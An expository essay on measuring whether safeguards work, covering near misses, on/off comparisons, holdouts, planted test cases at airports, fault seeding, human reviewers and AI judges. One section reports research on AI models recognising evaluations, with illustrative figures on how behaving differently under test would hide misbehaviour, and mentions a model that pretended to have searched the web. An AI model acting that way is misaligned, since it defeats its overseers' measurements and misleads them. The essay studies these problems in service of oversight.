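When several controls guard against the same accident, their owner can record how far each disturbance got before it was stopped. Suppose workers fill a fuel tank 1,000 times a year. In the first year, the level gets high enough to sound an alarm 50 times. In one of those cases, the operators respond too late and an automatic shut-off has to stop the flow. The next year there are 200 alarms and four shut-offs. There are no spills in either year.

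The outcome was the same in both years, but if the shut-off fails on 1% of demands, the expected rate rose from one spill in 100 years to one in 25. The counts also help locate the problem. The operators handled 98% of the alarms in both years, so the deterioration is in whatever normally keeps the level down.

Each stop by the shut-off is a near miss, an event in which one more failure would have caused harm. Precursors include near misses and also conditions, such as a backup pump that was broken for a month when nobody needed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed precursors at power reactors since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. For each event or condition, analysts enter the failed equipment into a risk model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed, allowing damage to the reactor core. A probability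 of at least one in a million qualifies as a precursor, and at least one in a thousand as a significant precursor. This gives the regulator a graded measure of how close plants have come to an accident that almost never happens.

The results are only as accurate as the model, and analysts can count only what somebody finds. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years, but the plant's record contained no sign of it until the discovery, when it became a significant precursor.

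Near-miss counts that depend on people's reports also change with people's willingness to report. Suppose a factory has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 20% of them, which makes 40 reports. A new manager halves the number of near misses and persuades staff to report 60%, which makes 60 reports. An executive who sees only the total will think that the factory has become more dangerous. If the manager had instead punished people for reporting, the total would have fallen. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would come out first.

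Automatic counts avoid much of this, because staff don't choose which surges a pressure recorder logs. Where only people can notice a near miss, a few automatic counts of similar events would help show whether a change in the number of reports comes from the hazards or from the reporting.

### Comparing the control on and off

The most direct measure of what a control absorbs is the difference in the outcome when someone switches it off. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, gives this comparison a formal basis. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record, *K*, is the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. A thermometer record that hardly moves has a short description, and an erratic one needs a longer description. Ruffini calls a regulator good if the gap

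Δ = *K*(record with the regulator off) − *K*(record with it on)

is greater than zero.

In the main theorem, each possible explanation of the record consists of a program for the world and a program for the regulator. If the two programs share *M* bits of information, the explanation's probability is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). Each extra bit in the gap, Δ, therefore halves this limit, unless the regulator also shares one more bit with the world. A large gap makes it very unlikely that the regulator is unrelated to what it regulates.

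Ruffini also proves that one quiet run with the regulator on establishes very little. A world program could carry out an elaborate calculation and, as its last step, multiply the result by the regulator's output. A regulator that always outputs zero would then produce a perfectly quiet record, even though it contains no information about the calculation. Comparing runs with the regulator on and off exposes this. Ruffini defines "off" as an output of zero, so the two records are identical and the gap is zero.

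Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with an ordinary file compressor. The experimenter records the system for equal times with the control on and off, compresses both records with the same program, and repeats the comparison. As a check, the experimenter also tests sham regulators, such as one with random output. If readings are independent and normally distributed, a controller that reduces the variation by a factor of 23, as Kennaway's did, shortens the compressed record by about 4.5 bits per reading.

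The measure is seriously flawed for safeguards because a system can produce a simple record without being safe. The pens in FirstEnergy's control room drew straight lines while the servers were down, and straight lines compress extremely well. A control that froze its own sensor would also score highly. Owners usually care about harm, so they would do better to compare how much harm occurs with the control on and off. Ruffini's argument for having the "off" run still applies to that comparison.

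### Letting a few cases through

A random holdout tests a control by letting a small, randomly chosen share of cases bypass it while the rest go through it as usual. Both groups then face the same disturbances on average. Switching the control off for a month and comparing that month with the one before can mislead, because the disturbances may have changed.

Suppose a payment company handles a million payments a month and exempts a random 1% from its fraud filter. Customers later report fraud in 50 of the 10,000 exempt payments, or 0.5%, and in 990 of the other 990,000, or 0.1%. The filter is therefore stopping about 80% of the fraud in the payments it checks, or about 3,960 cases a month. Because the exempt group had only 50 frauds, the 95% range for that estimate is wide, from roughly 2,600 to 5,300. To get the estimate, the company lets through about 40 frauds a month that the filter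 would have stopped.

The calculation works only if somebody eventually notices the harm. Customers notice stolen money, but the people whose data was stolen from Equifax had no way to detect the theft. A holdout also misses deterrence, because thieves who don't know which payments are exempt will stay away from all of them. The number of frauds stopped therefore understates what the company would lose by removing the filter entirely.

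For many safeguards, a holdout would be too dangerous. Nobody would remove the relief valves from a random 1% of boilers, for example. The experiment would also produce little data. If each of 1,000 boilers needs its valve once in ten years on average, the ten without valves would together provide only about one observation a year, each at the risk of an explosion.

One safer substitute is to let cases bypass the control only when something else will catch them. A company with an automatic filter on requests to an AI model could send a random sample of unfiltered requests to staff, who would decide on each one before the model answered. Staff would then learn how many dangerous requests arrive and could compare that with how many the filter would have stopped. Another substitute is to exempt only cases where little is at stake, such as payments under $20, although a filter that works on small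 frauds may not work on large ones.

Sometimes an engineer can calculate the "off" run. In Kennaway's system, subtracting the output from the controlled quantity gives *P* − *O* = *D*, which is what *P* would have been without the controller. For a real boiler, an engineer could use the heat supplied to estimate how far the pressure would have risen if the valve had stayed shut. The estimate depends on the engineer's equations, and a small deliberate disturbance is a good way to check them.

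These methods all work best on controls that act often. A thermostat or fraud filter counteracts something every day, so its owner can collect a lot of evidence in a month. A sprinkler that has never been exposed to a fire has absorbed nothing, so its owner still has to rely on tests.

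## Do planted test cases stand for real ones?

Testing a control, such as a sprinkler, is useful only if a control that responds to artificial demands would also respond to real ones. People who distrust tests often doubt that it would. Planted cases are a good way to check, because they pass through the control alongside real ones. Airports have planted false weapons for many years, and they also run a second kind of test that researchers can compare with the first.

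### False weapons in X-ray images

Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so an airport can't judge its screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, by how many they catch. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, an officer checks the bag further, for instance by hand. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few projections, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

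The score directly measures how well someone spots stored pictures. To find out whether it predicts more than that, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get bags containing prohibited items through X-ray screening.

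Screeners who caught more projections also caught more of these covert items. On average they found 79% of the items, and screeners with a projection score one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding one. That works out to roughly 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the average and 72% for one a standard deviation below. The scores therefore help to rank screeners, but they overstate how much screeners catch, because screeners found a larger share of the projections than of the covert items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on projections to detect 90% of actual threats.

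Ranking individuals also takes many plants, especially when nearly everyone catches nearly all of them, because the results then give little indication of who would miss a bomb. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people rather than luck. By the last half-year, the average score had risen to around 90%, and reaching the same 70% took 189 projections. Raising that share to 90%, the ideal level given in textbooks for decisions about individuals, would have taken 728 projections, more than any screener saw in that time.

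### What undercover inspectors found

Covert tests in the United States have had much worse results. In 2015 undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials quoted in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Officers caught about 4% of the attempts (95% interval roughly 1% to 12%). The department's inspector general has never confirmed the figure, and the unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), omits both the number of tests and the results.

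The inspector general, John Roth (2015), told Congress that the testers in the new round were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent across eight airports. His testimony counts against one possible defence, that the testers were unusually skilled. Two years earlier, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had described the agency's own undercover testers that way, calling them "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

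A second round in 2017 went somewhat better. A source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". The inspector general issued another classified report in November 2025, which found serious vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026). No failure rate from it has become public. The department classified one finding so highly that only 13 people could see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

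The American 4% and the European 79% come from different tests. The European figure covers only items hidden in bags and inspected by X-ray. The 2015 American round tested body scanners and the officers who followed up their alarms. In one test, a metal detector went off as it should, but the officer who then patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Projecting pictures onto X-ray images could not have revealed that weakness. A planted case tests only the part of the control it passes through, so a checkpoint can score high on projections and still miss most weapons carried on the body.

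### Estimating what nobody found

If a control catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. It might miss anywhere from one case in a hundred to one in three. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 94%. But the interval accounts only for chance. If the planted cases are easier to catch than real ones, the estimate will be too high for real cases, and planting more of the same kind won't correct it.

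Planted cases can also help estimate how many real cases everyone has missed. In software this is called fault seeding. Suppose someone hides 20 faults in a program, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 15 of them and 6 real ones. The reviewers found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the real ones, the program had 6/0.75 = 8 real faults, and two remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

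The calculation depends on planted and real faults being equally easy to find. The table shows how the estimate changes if they are not.

| Share of real faults that reviewers find | Estimated real faults | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (easier than the plants) | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 75% (the same) | 8 | 2 |
| 50% (harder) | 12 | 6 |
| 25% (much harder) | 24 | 18 |

With only 20 planted faults, the reviewers' true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so the estimate could range from 6.6 to 11.8 even if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

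Programmers have studied that condition more closely than most, because of a technique called mutation testing. A tool makes a copy of a program with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to", and runs the program's automatic tests on the copy. If any test fails, the change has been caught. The tool repeats this with thousands of copies, called mutants, and reports the share caught. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and the reported share is too low unless someone removes those mutants.

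In 2014 René Just and colleagues compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. The tests that exposed the other 27% caught no additional mutants, so a test suite could catch every mutant and still miss those faults.

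Other results are less encouraging. Mike Papadakis and colleagues found in 2018 that the link between mutation scores and real faults was weak once they compared only test suites of the same size. Larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults, which explains much of the apparent link. In 2005, James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche found that mutants were about as hard to catch as real faults, but that faults planted by hand were harder. If that holds for the reviewers in the example, they have probably missed fewer than two real faults. Someone who plants faults by hand therefore can't assume they know whether those faults are too easy to catch.

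### Plants that look artificial

Projected weapons can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, a weapon might pass straight through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The rate was 65% for projections onto loose items in trays, compared with 8% for bags. An airport could avoid most of these problems by projecting weapons only onto bags, but then it couldn't measure how well screeners inspect trays.

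Screeners at this airport caught 88% of all projections. If they caught 98% of the unrealistic third, they caught about 83% of the rest, and the lower figure would be the better guide to how often they catch real weapons. Screeners might also learn to look for the flaws in the unrealistic images instead of the weapons, which would raise their scores and make passengers less safe.

Repeating test images has a similar effect. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores rose at the airport they studied, but couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years.

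### Plants that are too common

At that airport, 2.9% of bags contained a projected weapon, or about one in 34. Airports keep the rate high partly because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The projections may therefore help screeners catch a real bomb, but the score measures the performance of screeners who expect to find something every few minutes. Their detection rate would probably fall if the airport switched the system off. Projections can also hinder detection, because a screener may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that a suspicious item in it was not a projection.

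According to the page for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), which also tracks the TSA's response to GAO's recommendations, the TSA analysed several months of projection results in 2017. It concluded that projection kept officers vigilant but that the results were of little use for designing training.

Frequent plants can also make a control's alarms look more trustworthy than they are. Suppose a filter catches 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 3% of cases are plants, about 74% of alarms are correct. Without plants, if one case in 100,000 is dangerous, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is correct. The filter's sensitivity is the same in both situations, but without plants, the staff who answer its alarms would deal almost entirely with false ones.

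### When the control recognises the test

People who know they are being tested try harder. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared two sets of covert TSA tests, one run by local airport staff and the other by visitors from headquarters. The sets used the same scenarios and totaled about 15,600 tests. At checkpoints, officers caught more in the local tests in each of three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for good data. The rates are classified. For checked baggage, the two sets agreed.

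GAO saw likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. In a passage from GAO's earlier report, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, TSA officials said that officers at forty airports did worse when outside contractors ran the tests.

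An AI model can also recognise a test. This matters when the model's own restraint is the control, as in Khurdi's experiment with agents that could change a company's records. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. Either way, evaluators learn little about how it would behave with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the record's score. Each model's result is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models achieved between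 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families compared, the newest model did best, so later models may do better still.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They took their real conversations from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the company's own traffic. They asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

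Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 98.9% of tests correctly, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.011%. If it also misclassifies 5.38% of real conversations as tests, the rate for users will be about 0.95%, which is about 86 times higher.

No one has shown that models in general behave so differently in tests and in real use, and a model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. One way to look for such behaviour is to read a model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote about being tested far more often in tests of its alignment than in real use. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and in real traffic, cautions that a lack of such remarks is no evidence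 that the model is unaware of a test.

### Making plants from real cases

A common way to address these problems is to build planted cases from past incidents. The TSA's archived page *Covert Testing* describes a library of tens of thousands of projected images, to which the agency regularly added threats from new intelligence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. After a model for long-running tasks took unwanted actions during internal use, the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in production.

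Such plants are at least realistic, but they represent only the incidents that somebody discovered. A test built from Equifax's known incidents in early 2017 would not have included a theft through a portal that nobody could inspect. Incidents are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content, which consist of real prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A random sample of ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. (Both figures cover only types whose frequency changed by at least half.)

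The researchers built the random sample by replaying real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply, so it faced real users' requests in their original wording. GPT-5.2 labelled at most 14% of these replayed conversations as tests, no more than 2.6 times the rate for real traffic. In the illustration above, evaluators using replay would have measured at least 0.86%, close to the true 0.95%.

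OpenAI also used replay to directly test a control, a monitor it had built that follows an agent's work over a whole session and can pause it. The company reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

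This is better evidence than invented cases because the model had actually misbehaved in those situations. But OpenAI gives no numbers, and a small set would leave the miss rate uncertain even if the monitor had caught everything. A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a miss rate of about 14%. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations exactly. Only the replays in which it misbehaved belong in the count, because the others gave the monitor nothing to catch. And since the company designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, they may do worse on other kinds.

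### Hiding the test and checking it against real finds

Testers can also do more to keep a test secret. At one TSA office described by GAO, teams don't tell the airport's security director until just before they begin. They test several checkpoints at the same moment and then leave, because word spreads once the first officers learn of the test. Each tester has a detailed cover story for the trip. Analysts discard the result if the officer has faced the same item in an earlier test.

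These precautions hide when a test happens, but a planted case that looks odd can still reveal the test. Mixing standard tests into an AI model's real traffic helps little if the model can recognise nearly all of them by their content. Blind insertion works best with planted cases that are already realistic, such as replayed conversations.

The only way to know whether planted cases stand for real ones is to compare the two, however carefully the plants were made. Suppose a company's filter on requests to an AI model catches 18 of 20 planted requests. Staff then read a random sample of real requests, without seeing which ones the filter flagged, and find 40 dangerous ones. If the filter flagged 24 of those 40, its sensitivity to real cases is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 75%. The plants were probably too easy, and the company should rely on the lower figure. Even that may be too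 high if the staff tend to miss the same dangerous requests as the filter.

Williams and colleagues made such a comparison, recording their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how it had behaved in real use. Across three models and 20 types of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 alone, replay did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

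The replay also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real service, since replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gave a similarly wrong answer. Only the later comparison with the actual rate revealed the error.

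Comparing planted cases with real ones requires enough real cases. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including one. For harms that rare, evaluators still have to invent test cases, and they may wait years for a real one to compare them with.

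## Do a reviewer's approvals show that anyone looked?

Many organisations have a person approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs a clinical note that software drafted, or a bank employee confirms a recommendation to refuse a loan. The reviewer is a control, and an approval is equivalent to a detector raising no alert. Unlike an empty log, a record of approvals shows how many cases reached the reviewer, but the reviewer may have examined far fewer. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the case or clicked without reading it.

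### What a rejection rate can establish

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer should reject about seven. Each case has a 0.7% chance of ending in a rejection, so the chance of no rejections is 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A manager who sees 1,000 approvals in a row should conclude that the reviewer has probably stopped looking or that the error rate is well below 1%.

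The manager can't tell which without knowing the error rate, and many organisations don't know it. If the system makes one error in 10,000 cases, the same careful reviewer has a 93% chance of rejecting nothing, compared with 100% for a reviewer who approves everything unread. The record is almost equally probable either way, so it is very weak evidence of whether the reviewer looked.

A few rejections don't settle the matter either. Seven rejections in 1,000 cases could come from any of these combinations:

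| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors rejected | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 100% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1% | 70% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 2% | 35% | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 7% | 10% | 70 | 7 | 63 |

The rejection rate gives only the product of the system's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches. If a reviewer rejects none of 1,000 cases, the rule of three limits that product to about 0.3%. This limit fits a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in a system that is wrong 0.4% of the time, but also one who catches 3% of errors in a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

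The table also assumes that every rejection is correct. A reviewer who knows that managers watch the rejection rate could reject seven cases at random. If 1% of cases contain an error, the chance that at least one of those seven contains one is only about 7%. Rereading the seven cases would expose this and would take little time.

If an organisation assigns cases to reviewers at random, it can also compare their rejection rates without knowing the error rate. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, and one rejects 10 while the other rejects 1. If both applied the same standard, a gap that wide would arise only about 1% of the time. The first reviewer is probably too strict or the second too lenient, and someone can reread the rejected cases to find out which. But the comparison won't reveal a problem if both reviewers approve everything unread, because both rejection rates will be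 zero.

### Missing what the computer doesn't mention

Reviewers often rely on software to flag the cases that need attention. An omission error occurs when a person fails to act because no automatic aid prompted them. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on such errors, and Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew simulated flights on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the map and gauges were always right.

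The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The NASA report also says that the aided students responded correctly to 65% of these events, but its own average implies 59%.)

On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed the bad advice 65% of the time, and the researchers called these mistakes commission errors. Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.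 Asking reviewers how carefully they check is therefore a poor way to learn how carefully they do.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without the aid, so it would be worth keeping if only the total mattered. But they did far worse than the unaided students on the events the aid got wrong, and a reviewer whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes matters most when the system is wrong.

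Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Skitka told some that they must verify the aid's advice and gave others a full explanation of omission and commission errors. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each piece of advice. The full explanation reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. None of the remedies detectably reduced omission errors, and the students still missed an average of 1.85 events out of six.

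It is unsurprising that the "Verify" prompt didn't help, because it appeared only when the aid gave advice, so students didn't see it when the aid missed an event. The finding that a second student didn't help is more worrying for organisations that require two signatures. But the second students also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a colleague with no other work.

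Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain these errors mainly through attention. Their review of earlier experiments found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People then give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. This is often a sensible use of limited time, which may be why instructions alone do so little. The finding also suggests that a reviewer with no other work is more likely to catch an error than one who must clear 200 cases by the end of the day, even if both have had the same training.

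### When errors are rare

A reviewer of a good AI system has a further problem, because the system's errors are rare and people miss a larger share of what they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

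The total number of misses still falls, but each target is about four times as likely to be missed. At these rates, 1,000 images would yield 35 misses out of 500 targets in the first case and three out of 10 in the second. If a company measures its reviewers' catch rate while the AI system makes many mistakes and then improves the system, the old rate will probably overstate the share of mistakes they now catch.

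The searchers may have become less willing to say "yes, there is a target", or less able to see it. In the standard psychological model, a searcher gets some evidence for a target from each image and says "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. The table gives an invented example of a reviewer who could fail in either way.

| Reviewer | Errors missed | Good cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
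| At the start | 16% | 16% |
| Demands more evidence before rejecting | 31% | 7% |
| Has become worse at telling errors from good cases | 31% | 16% |

The last two reviewers miss the same share of errors. They differ in how many good cases they reject, so an organisation needs both figures to know what has gone wrong. (The model measures evidence in standard deviations. Errors average two more than good cases at first and 1.5 more for the last reviewer. The threshold is one above the average good case, or 1.5 for the reviewer who demands more evidence.)

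Most of the effect seems to come from a change in how much evidence people demand before saying "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research, including a previous meta-analysis. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. The paper also describes several experiments, on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, in which this shift appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. A loan reviewer who seldom hears what happened to approved cases might be less affected.

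*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found the effect without such feedback and offers a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. If that is right, many of the misses are failures to see the target after all, because an inattentive person takes in less of the image. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so tiredness, for example, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

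Dewis and colleagues also found that people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer that there was no target. This limits what managers can infer from review times. If a reviewer approves a 20-page file four seconds after opening it, that is strong evidence that they didn't read it, but an approval after ten minutes is only weak evidence that they did.

Few remedies for the rare-target effect have worked well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. It also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases among the real ones did not improve detection over having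 two people read each image. Planted cases may still be useful for measuring reviewers' performance, even where they don't improve it.

### Doctors reviewing AI output

Research on doctors suggests that expertise offers only partial protection. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before sending it, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

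On these figures, only about a quarter to a third of the doctors fixed a given error. Some of the others edited the draft but left the error in, so even an edit doesn't prove that the doctor checked the draft. Because 22% of the drafts were faulty, rarity can't explain the missed errors. The doctors might well have done worse if only 1% had been faulty. But no real patient was waiting for these replies, and four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a message.

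In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the last 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

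Computer advice can also help reviewers. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 senior medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. Correct alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors they overlooked by 38% to 47%, depending on the task, compared with no automatic alerts. Incorrect support increased that number by 25% to 33%. Whether such support improves safety therefore depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone else notices its errors.

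### AI judges that overlook what is missing

Because human reviewers are slow and expensive, many companies have a second AI model, which engineers call a judge, check the first one's work. A judge's threshold doesn't drift after 500 clean cases, as a bored person's can, but it can still miss certain kinds of errors, and its approvals won't show that it does.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on clinical notes. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and in published audits its most common error was leaving something out. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy that had one known flaw. In 298 pairs, the copy left out a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy. In the other 202, it had a false addition or alteration.

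They then tested eight judge designs and measured how often each scored the flawed note below its clean twin, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. In practice, a judge is given a single note without its twin. Under that condition, the best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean ones.

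A pass from that judge is almost no evidence that a note is complete. If 10% of notes lack an important fact, 9.8% of the notes that pass will still lack one.

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. They told the judge to look for missing information as well as false statements, changed its answer from yes or no to a score, asked it eight times instead of once, reworded its instructions, and had an optimising program rewrite them. Most of these changes made the judge flag more or fewer notes, whether or not facts were missing. One rewording raised detection from 13% to 26% without extra false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes, which the researchers considered too many for practical use.

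Their explanation is that the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but has no text to compare when a fact is missing. The approach that worked best was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of clean ones. Doing it within one request flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. With the second version, a pass would lower the chance that a note lacks an important fact from 10% to about 7%, and the judge still passes nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Both versions also performed poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

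The remedies may have failed partly because of budget limits, as well as the judges' own weaknesses. The researchers ran their basic designs without letting the model reason before answering, to match the budgets they think companies use. The single-request version, which came from the optimising program, had looked useless under that limit but became useful once the model could reason through the list. Two of the basic designs had the same weakness when run on another company's model that always reasons, though one of them flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes with few false alarms.

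Human reviewers may have a different weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught missing information about as often as false information, and rarely caught either. A person and a judge might therefore catch different errors, which would make them more useful together than two judges. The comparison is loose, because the doctors were editing messages to patients and the judges were checking notes. A company could find out whether this holds for its own work by giving both the same planted errors.

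### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

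Article 14 was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026, under the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

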